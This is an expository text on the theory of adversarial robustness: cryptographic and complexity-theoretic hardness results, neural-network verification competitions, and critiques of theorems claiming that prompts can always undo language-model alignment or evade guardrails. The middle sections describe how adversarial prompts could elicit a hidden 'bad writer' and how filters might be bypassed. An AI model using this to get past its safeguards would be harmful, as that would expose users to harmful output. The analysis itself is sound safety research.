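A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaces the restriction on learners with assumptions from cryptography. It starts with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string of bits into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The classifier has to decide whether a string came from the generator or is random.

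Suppose the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000. It has at most $2^{500}$ outputs, so a random string has less than a one in two billion chance of being within 100 bit flips of any of them. A classifier that answers "generated" for every string within 50 flips of an output is therefore almost always right, even after an attacker flips any 50 bits. But no efficient algorithm can compute this classifier, or do noticeably better than guessing even without an attack, because that would break the generator.

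Bubeck and colleagues get a classifier that runs quickly by using a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The secret is a pair of large primes. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo their product and records whether each result is odd or even. Recognising the outputs efficiently without the primes would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, roughly that no efficient algorithm can tell squares from non-squares modulo such a product. A number of examples proportional to the secret's length in bits is enough to identify it.

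Bubeck and colleagues state that this task has an efficient classifier that withstands large changes. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the secret helps to recognise only undamaged outputs. If an attacker flips three bits of a 2,000-bit string, the classifier can try all 1.3 billion ways to undo them. For ten bits, there are about $3\times10^{26}$ ways. Whether the primes allow a faster method seems to depend on open questions in number theory.

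Degwekar and colleagues solve the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can repair damage. (The simplest such code repeats each bit three times and takes a majority vote.) They also use a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which gives one bit for each string $x$ and looks random to any efficient algorithm that lacks the key $k$. The examples are

$$\text{label 0: }\big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,F_k(x))\big),\qquad \text{label 1: }\big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

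The first bit reveals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. The attacker sets that bit to 0 on every input. Someone with the key can still decode the rest, compute $F_k(x)$ and compare it with the encoded bit, even if the attacker flips an eighth of all the bits. A learner without the key has to predict $F_k(x)$ for a new $x$, which is no easier than predicting a coin toss. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers generally believe there are, but nobody has proved it.

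If a truly random function replaces $F_k$, the result needs no unproved assumption. There are far more functions than short programs, so no efficient program can predict a typical function. Therefore no efficient robust classifier exists, although a slow one does. But nobody can generate the examples efficiently either.

The last construction uses a random linear code, a set of bit strings where the sum of any two, added bit by bit without carrying, is also in the set. Strings in the code have one label, and the same strings with every bit flipped have the other. From enough examples, a learner can work out the code by solving linear equations, and can also generate new examples. But if the attacker flips some bits at random, the equations become unreliable, and finding the label becomes a version of "learning parity with noise", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

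The difficulty depends on how many bits the attacker flips. The paper considers two cases, which for strings of 10,000 bits correspond to about 10 and 1,000 flips. Someone who knows a secret about the code can still classify efficiently in the first case, but a stronger assumption implies that no efficient classifier works in the second.

### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

| Task | Unproved assumption | Robust classifier | Change it withstands |
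|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | None, but the result covers only statistical-query learners | Efficient, but hard to learn | Almost of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ |
| Generated or random string | Pseudorandom generators exist | Too slow to run | A fixed share of the bits |
| Generator with a trapdoor | Quadratic residuosity | Efficient, but hard to learn | A fixed number of bits |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist | Efficient, but hard to learn | An eighth of the bits |
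| Encoded random function | None | Too slow to run | A fixed share of the bits |
| Linear code, few flips | Learning parity with noise is hard | Efficient, but hard to learn | Of order $\sqrt m$ for $m$ bits |
| Linear code, many flips | The same problem is hard even with a short hint that took unlimited time to prepare | Too slow to run | A fixed share of the bits |

All these tasks are contrived. Most combine an obvious clue that the attacker can erase with a reliable one that the designer has hidden. Photographs may well contain fragile clues, but nothing suggests that recognising the shape of a cat requires a secret key. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and note that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

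### The win-win theorem

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, which starts from a failure to learn and ends with a cryptographic tool. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier, but an efficient attacker can alter inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier does better than guessing. Then one-way functions exist:

1. Let the attacker alter random inputs of each label. This produces two distributions of altered inputs.
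2. The robust classifier labels nearly all of these inputs correctly, so the two distributions hardly overlap.
3. No efficient algorithm can tell the distributions apart, because a learner could use any such algorithm as a classifier.
4. An older theorem turns any two distributions with these properties into a one-way function, provided that an efficient program can generate them.

If the task meets some further conditions, it even yields a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The result is "win-win" because we either learn a robust classifier or gain new cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images led to public-key encryption, so they suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that an efficient method can find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one.

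The theorem gives only limited support to this optimism. It requires a single attack program that defeats every efficient learner, as Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge. Attacks on real networks usually target one network and don't reliably fool others. Real networks could therefore remain vulnerable without giving us any cryptography.

### Checking a single input

Once a designer has a network, it takes further computation to check whether it is robust at a given input. Four classes of yes-or-no questions describe how hard this is:

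- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
- $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there an A such that every B passes this test?", where the test takes polynomial time.

A question is hard for a class if answering it efficiently would let us answer every question in the class efficiently. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P and that $\Sigma_2^P$ is larger than NP, but nobody has proved either.

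Deciding whether a network has an adversarial example within a given limit is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed example by running the network. In 2017, Katz and co-authors proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks, whose units return $\max(z,0)$, is NP-complete. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends this result to adversarial attacks.

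The reason is that a small network can represent a logic puzzle. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and it is NP-complete. Give each variable a pixel, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A unit that computes $\max(c-a-b,0)$ then returns 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each pixel $x_i$, two more units can compute $\min(x_i,1-x_i)$, which is zero only if the pixel is fully black or white. Let the score be

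$$s=1-\sum_{\text{conditions}}(\text{1 if it fails, 0 if it holds})-\sum_i\min(x_i,1-x_i),$$

where the units supply the terms of the first sum, and let the label be "yes" if $s$ is at least 1 and "no" otherwise. A uniformly mid-grey picture gets "no". An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn this into "yes" exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast program that could find adversarial examples in every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

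The opposite question, whether no adversarial example exists, is therefore coNP-complete. A successful attack is easy to verify, but a true claim of robustness may have no short proof.

### Finding robust parameters

Marro and Lombardi's main theorem is about training. They prove that deciding whether any allowed setting of a network's parameters makes it robust at one given input is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. This problem is therefore harder than finding an attack if, as most researchers believe, $\Sigma_2^P$ is larger than NP.

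For example, suppose a network has one parameter $p$ and one pixel $y$, both true or false, and computes "$p$ or $y$". If $p$ is true, the answer is "yes" whatever the pixel, but if $p$ is false, an attacker can change the answer by changing the pixel. With 100 parameters and 100 pixels, a designer who tries everything has to check each of $2^{100}$ settings against $2^{100}$ pictures.

If the designer could set every weight to zero, the network would be constant and the question trivial, so the theorem includes a rule for which settings are valid. (The printed formula only requires a setting to be robust if it is valid, a condition that every invalid setting meets. The theorem makes sense only if the setting has to be both valid and robust.)

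A defender can reverse the imbalance by checking each input as it arrives. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack defence searches for a differently labelled input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the one it receives. If the search is exact, an attacker limited to $\varepsilon$ cannot succeed, because the search would find the original input. An attacker with a larger limit must find an altered input that has a different label and is robust within $\varepsilon$. This is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

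### Worst cases and ordinary networks

These theorems don't establish how hard it is to attack or verify an ordinary network. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and NP-hardness means only that no efficient method works on all such networks, assuming P and NP differ. An attacker usually faces an easier problem. Marro and Lombardi tested seven standard attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks small enough for the exact robust radius to be computed. Together, the attacks overestimated the radius by only 2.0% to 4.7% on average, so an attacker loses little by not solving the problem exactly.

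Worst-case hardness doesn't stop the defender either, because the defender chooses the network and can train one that is easy to verify, or use an approximate certificate instead of exact verification. A defence that relied on attackers running out of time would need nearly every case to be hard, which is the kind of assumption cryptography makes. Cryptographic work also shows that inspecting a model cannot always reveal that it lacks robustness.

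Marro and Lombardi argue that the gap between attacking and robust training helps explain why attackers keep defeating defences. They acknowledge that their theorem is about the worst case, but point out that logic problems with the same "there is, such that for every" form are also much harder to solve in practice than ordinary 3-SAT. This makes their explanation plausible, but many defences failed for simpler reasons, such as misleading gradients, that can be understood without the theorem.

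### What verifiers can do in 2025 and 2026

Most of the strongest exact verifiers first compute bounds on a network's outputs, using more precise methods than interval analysis. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be either zero or positive and considers the two cases separately. Once a case fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear and easy to check. But 50 undecided units can produce $2^{50}$ cases, so the verifier has to settle most of them in large groups.

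An annual competition compares these programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 programs and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are its results on four of the sets:

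| Problems | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Images, with a short time limit (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Images, with networks trained for certification | Not stated | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

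The aircraft problems show how much verifiers have improved, since they originally took from seconds to days and some runs never finished. The CIFAR-100 figure understates what the winner can do, because the organisers of that set removed images that a simpler method could verify.

The last row comes from a larger test of six networks, in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions. It left 2,994 unanswered after spending about 35 days of computing time on them. For one CIFAR-10 network at a largest-entry limit of 2/255, certified accuracy was 60.3%, and 14.3% of the questions were left unanswered. The network's true accuracy under attack is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. A narrower network reached a certified accuracy of 66.0%, above the 62.7% in the earlier comparison at that limit.

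The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, but in some of its verification problems the attacker can change just one pixel. The two vision transformers, whose design resembles that of language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers reduced the number of layers and other components because transformers are hard to verify.

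Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. If two verifiers disagree, the organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but have no equally simple test for a claim of robustness. Some problem sets therefore include questions with known answers, such as 100 networks that encode logic puzzles. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to output proofs of robustness that other programs could check.

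## Testing recent proofs: three theorems about language models and general AI

A verifier can wrongly report that a network is robust, and a paper can wrongly report that robustness is impossible. Before relying on a new impossibility theorem, a reader should ask four questions:

1. What exactly does the theorem state?
2. Does the proof establish that statement?
3. Does the summary in words follow from the statement?
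4. Do deployed systems meet the assumptions?

A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, Lean confirmed the proofs behind the Defense Trilemma, but their assumptions don't hold for literal text. Three other papers, about language models and general AI, have problems at different points.

### A bad writer inside the model

A language model writes text by choosing each piece at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Designers train it to make harmful text unlikely, a process called alignment. Wolf, Levine and colleagues (2023) ask in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* whether an attacker can undo this training with a suitable prompt. They claim in the abstract that for any behaviour with a non-zero probability, there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. In an informal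 version, they go further and claim that some prompt makes the model behave badly with probability 1.

The formal theorem assumes much more than a non-zero probability. It gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and splits the model's distribution over whole texts into two components:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

It is as if the model tossed a biased coin before the first word and then let either a bad writer, $P_-$, or a good writer, $P_+$, produce the entire text. The theorem makes three assumptions:

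- The probability $\alpha$ of the bad writer is above zero, however small.
- After every possible prompt, the bad writer's next sentence has an average score of at most $\gamma$, which is a negative number.
- The two writers remain distinguishable. In a text by the bad writer, each new sentence adds more than $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of $P_-(\text{text})/P_+(\text{text})$.

The conclusion is that for any $\epsilon>0$, there is a prompt of

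$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\epsilon+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below $\gamma+\epsilon$. The proof has three steps:

1. Let the bad writer produce $k$ sentences. The logarithm of the ratio is then above $\beta k$ on average, so at least one text of this length has a ratio above $e^{\beta k}$.
2. Use that text as the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad writer is at work are now $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the ratio.
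3. The model's average score differs from the bad writer's by at most twice the probability that remains on the good writer. At the stated length, this is less than $\epsilon$.

This proof is correct. To see it at work, suppose that the bad writer is rude in 90% of sentences and the good writer in 1%, that every sentence is independent of the others, and that the bad writer has a probability of one in a million. Each rude sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad writer by 90:

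| Rude sentences in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad writer | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 0.8% | 42% | 98.5% | 99.98% |
| Probability that the next sentence is rude | 1% | 1% | 1.7% | 39% | 89% | 90% |

If a rude sentence scores −1 and a polite one 1, the bad writer averages −0.8. Four rude sentences bring the model's average below −0.7, and the theorem guarantees that some five-sentence prompt will. The prompt length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so making the bad writer a million times rarer adds only three sentences. So training that makes bad behaviour very rare gives little protection if it leaves the bad writer in place.

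### Models that are not such a mixture

The abstract's claim doesn't follow from the theorem. Early readers of the paper gave a counterexample, a model that ignores its prompt. If every sentence it writes is bad with probability 1%, then bad behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely.

This model doesn't contain a bad writer in the theorem's sense. If every sentence scores −1 or 1, a writer whose average score is always negative produces $k$ bad sentences in a row with probability above $2^{-k}$. The model does so with probability $100^{-k}$. For any fixed $\alpha > 0$, this is less than $\alpha 2^{-k}$ once $k$ is large enough, so the model can't contain such a writer with probability $\alpha$.

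A model can also respond to its prompt and still resist attack. Suppose that in the earlier example the good writer takes over again with probability one half before each sentence. The bad writer then produces the next sentence at most half the time, however long and rude the prompt is. The probability that the sentence is rude is at most 45.5%, and the average score stays above zero.

Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by noting that training text comes from many sources, so one can write the model's distribution as a sum over sources and sort these into good and bad. Any distribution can be split in two, but the paper also makes the stronger assumption that the bad part stays bad after every prompt, including a long and polite one. A trained network might infer which source the prompt resembles and imitate that source to the end, but it doesn't have to. The assumption is plausible for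 attacks in which the user asks the model to play a villain, and the paper covers these by extending its framework to many writers, called personas.

Deployed systems also have filters. In the example, a filter that replaces nine out of ten rude sentences with a refusal would keep the chance of rudeness at or below 9% after every prompt. The theorem gives no reason to expect that an attacker could bypass the filter, though one might.

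### Prompt length and repeated sampling

Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a length at which some adversarial prompt works, but a much shorter one may work too, as an appendix to the paper acknowledges. The theorem therefore does not establish their conclusion that a better aligned model requires a longer adversarial prompt, so that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect it. If the bad writer puts a certain password in 1% of its sentences and the good writer puts it in one in $10^{14}$, a single sentence with the password multiplies the odds in favor of the bad writer by a trillion. The theorems about conversations, and about instructions that the designer places before the user's prompt, also show that a longer attack is enough without showing that it is necessary.

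The theorem about best-of-$n$ sampling is false as stated. In this method, the system generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. According to the theorem, the assumptions above still guarantee a prompt that misaligns the model, and this prompt needs only $\ln(n)/\beta$ more sentences. But in the example, even the bad writer is polite 10% of the time. Whatever the prompt, the probability that at least one of 100 answers is polite is above 99.99%, and the system then returns a polite one. The theorem becomes true if each of the bad writer's sentences must score at most $\gamma$, not just their average.

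### Experiments with substitute writers

Nobody knows how to extract the two writers from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta had already aligned, to display a bad trait such as disagreeableness. They then gave the original model prompts written by the copy. The original took on the trait after about three sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

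From such measurements, they suggest that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. The bad writer would then have a probability between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and with $\epsilon=0.1$ the theorem would guarantee a successful prompt of two to seven sentences. They also estimate $\beta$ to be one fifth as large for a version of the model without alignment training. From this they conjecture that alignment may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

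The experiments show that a few examples of a bad trait can bring out more of it in this model. They are weaker evidence that the model is the mixture described in the theorem, because a model that only imitated the style of the last few sentences would react the same way. Such a model could return to good behaviour after a few polite sentences, but the theorem's bad writer never does.

### Peer review and later papers

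Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) published the paper in the proceedings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and the Hebrew University's record marks it as peer-reviewed. In the published abstract, they add that the result holds within the limits of their framework.

Later papers don't always keep this qualification. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for testing groups of AI agents over long periods, credits Wolf and colleagues with proving that prompts of bounded length can elicit any behaviour that has a positive probability. Language models normally give every possible text a positive probability, so this would mean that a prompt can make any model do anything. *Emergence World* concludes from this and similar results that alignment training and output filters can't guarantee safety on their own. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't imply it for models that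 don't meet its assumptions.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a similar title but a very different result. Its "fundamental limit" is a trade-off curve that gives the highest reward training can achieve at each distance from the model's original distribution. Best-of-$n$ sampling comes close to this curve in tests on safety and summarising text. The limit is a standard for comparing alignment methods and has no bearing on whether an attacker can always succeed.

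### An unprovable truth about prompts

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, reaches the more sweeping conclusion that guardrails cannot reliably keep unacceptable prompts from a language model. Vassilev, who works at NIST, the US standards institute, bases this on a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks as unacceptable. A checker is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that for every checker, some true statement about prompts in $\Gamma$ has no proof that the checker accepts.

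The paper's example of such a truth is "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy. A guardrail that could never establish facts of this kind would have a serious problem. But the proof uses a different statement, that every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits. It follows Chaitin's argument:

1. There are only finitely many programs of at most $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since $\Gamma$ is infinite, some of its prompts have no program that short.
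2. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in $\Gamma$ and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof that every program for it is longer than $n$ bits.
3. The search program contains the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a part whose length is fixed. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is 20,000, the whole program has about 10,015 bits.
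4. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would output a prompt that supposedly has no program under 20,000 bits. The search therefore never succeeds, so the checker accepts no such proof.

This works if the checker never accepts a false statement and a program can list $\Gamma$. The unprovable truth is about how far one can compress a prompt, which has little to do with whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a request for bomb-making instructions ends with a million random digits. Almost certainly, no short program outputs the whole prompt, and a small checker can't prove this. The guardrail doesn't need that proof, because it can block the prompt after reading the first line.

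The step that lists $\Gamma$ also undermines the conclusion. The search program goes through all the unacceptable prompts up to a given length, then up to the next length, and so on. To do this, it must be able to tell which prompts are unacceptable, and any program that can do that is already a perfect guardrail for that policy.

### A guardrail that refuses everything

The theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system output undesirable information. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. With this guardrail, all prompts are in $\Gamma$, which is infinite, so the proof applies. There are still prompts whose shortest program the checker can't prove to be long, but no prompt evades the guardrail.

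The same problem arises with useful guardrails. A museum's information desk could pass ten approved questions to a language model and refuse everything else. The theorem holds for this system too, even though an attacker can get only those ten questions through to the model.

A different undecidability theorem could matter more for guardrails. *Emergence World* cites Glukhov and co-authors (2023) as arguing that censoring outputs by their meaning is undecidable. But even if no program can correctly sort all texts into acceptable and unacceptable, a filter can refuse every text that it can't show to be acceptable. Such a filter lets nothing unacceptable through, but it also refuses some harmless texts. Other results concern computing time. According to *Emergence World*, Ball and co-authors (2025) show that prompt filtering is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

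### The version for a finite context window

Real models accept prompts only up to a certain length, called the context window. The set of possible prompts is therefore finite, and so is $\Gamma$. Vassilev's second theorem covers this situation and again states that for every checker there is an unprovable truth. Its proof considers two cases.

In the first case, each prompt in $\Gamma$ is the output of some program of at most $n$ bits, so the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits" is false for every $x$ in $\Gamma$. Vassilev observes that the checker accepts no proof of this statement and considers the theorem satisfied. But the theorem requires a true statement that has no proof. This statement is false, so the checker should accept no proof of it.

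In the second case, some prompt in $\Gamma$ has no program of at most $n$ bits, and Vassilev repeats the argument about the search program, which is much shorter than $n$ bits "as n grows". But when $\Gamma$ is finite, $n$ can't grow without limit in this case, because a program can output any prompt by storing it in full. Once $n$ is slightly larger than the length of the longest prompt, the first case applies.

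The argument can still work for a small checker and a large window. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, a window of a million tokens holds 32 million bits, far more than the 20,000 in the example. But the theorem is stated for every checker, and that general claim is false for statements about program length. A finite set of prompts contains only finitely many true statements of the form "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". A checker could store them all in a table and accept each one without further proof. The search program would then have to contain the table, so it would no longer be short.

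No algorithm can compile such tables for every set of prompts, but a table exists for each set. Vassilev can't rule out a table for being too large, since the paper assumes that code can grow to a practically unlimited length.

For a finite window, a list of all unacceptable prompts would also be a perfect guardrail in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, which is too many to check. Vassilev similarly points out that no organisation can test every string that fits in the window. Neither this point nor the paper's practical advice, to keep looking for new adversarial prompts and update the policy to cover them, depends on a theorem.

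The manuscript doesn't name a journal, and the space for its DOI (the identifier of a published article) is blank. Nothing in the manuscript indicates peer review.

### Robustness to every perturbation

The third theorem fails because of a single inequality. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't a property that a system has by itself. An agent has it only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution $\mu$ over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One of the conditions in Majumdar's definition is robustness. Let $\Pi(\tau)$ be the agent's performance on a task $\tau$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\Delta$ be a perturbation, such as rewording the task. The agent is robust if, for every perturbation in a chosen family,

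$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\Delta(\tau))\ge\Pi(\tau)-\varepsilon\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

So performance may fall by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a share $\delta$ of tasks.

Theorem 6.5, "Impossibility of Universal Robustness", states that this guarantee fails whenever some perturbation in the family lowers performance by more than $\varepsilon$ on a set of tasks with positive probability. If $h$ is the probability of that set, the proof reads

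$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\Delta(\tau))\ge\Pi(\tau)-\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;1-h\;<\;1\;\le\;1-\delta .$$

The last step requires 1 to be at most $1-\delta$, which is true only if $\delta$ is zero. Majumdar allows any $\delta$ from 0 up to 1. Suppose rewording seriously harms performance on 1% of tasks and the guarantee allows this on up to 10%. Performance then holds up on 99% of tasks, more than the 90% required, so the guarantee holds and the theorem is false as stated.

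In the corrected theorem, the guarantee fails exactly when $h>\delta$ for some perturbation in the family. This only restates the definition, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular kind of robustness is impossible.

Truly universal robustness covers every possible change of task, so the most damaging perturbation turns every task into the one on which the agent does worst. The guarantee then provably holds only if the agent beats its worst performance by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a share $\delta$ of tasks. An agent that fails at everything meets this condition, just as a constant classifier withstands an unlimited attacker, but a useful agent usually doesn't. Majumdar is therefore right that a robustness claim is incomplete without a stated distribution and family of perturbations, but this follows from the definition and doesn't need Theorem 6.5.

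### Two related claims about general AI

A similar mistake affects the claim in Majumdar's abstract that "arbitrarily small perturbations of the task distribution" can invalidate AGI. The relevant theorem concerns breadth, the condition that the agent fails on at most a share $\delta$ of tasks. It considers a new distribution that puts more weight on the tasks the agent fails. But the proof works only if the distribution shifts by more than $\delta$ in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks.

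If an agent fails on 2% of tasks and the condition tolerates 10%, a shift of 5% can raise the failures to at most 7%, so the agent still passes. A shift can make the agent fail the condition only if it is larger than the unused tolerance, which is 8% here. Only an agent that already fails on exactly the tolerated share is vulnerable to arbitrarily small shifts.

Majumdar also claims that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it has AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget, which can make the question decidable. Suppose there are a thousand tasks with finite lists of goals and perturbations, the tasks and agents involve no randomness, and every agent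 must finish each task within a million steps. A certifier can then run the agent on every task with every goal and perturbation, and check each condition in the definition.

The paper lists no journal or conference, and the current online version still contains the faulty step in Theorem 6.5. Its claim about certification would hold only if the agents had no time limit, or if some other assumption stopped the certifier from running them. Running the agents on a realistic number of tasks might take far too long, but that limit doesn't come from Rice's theorem.
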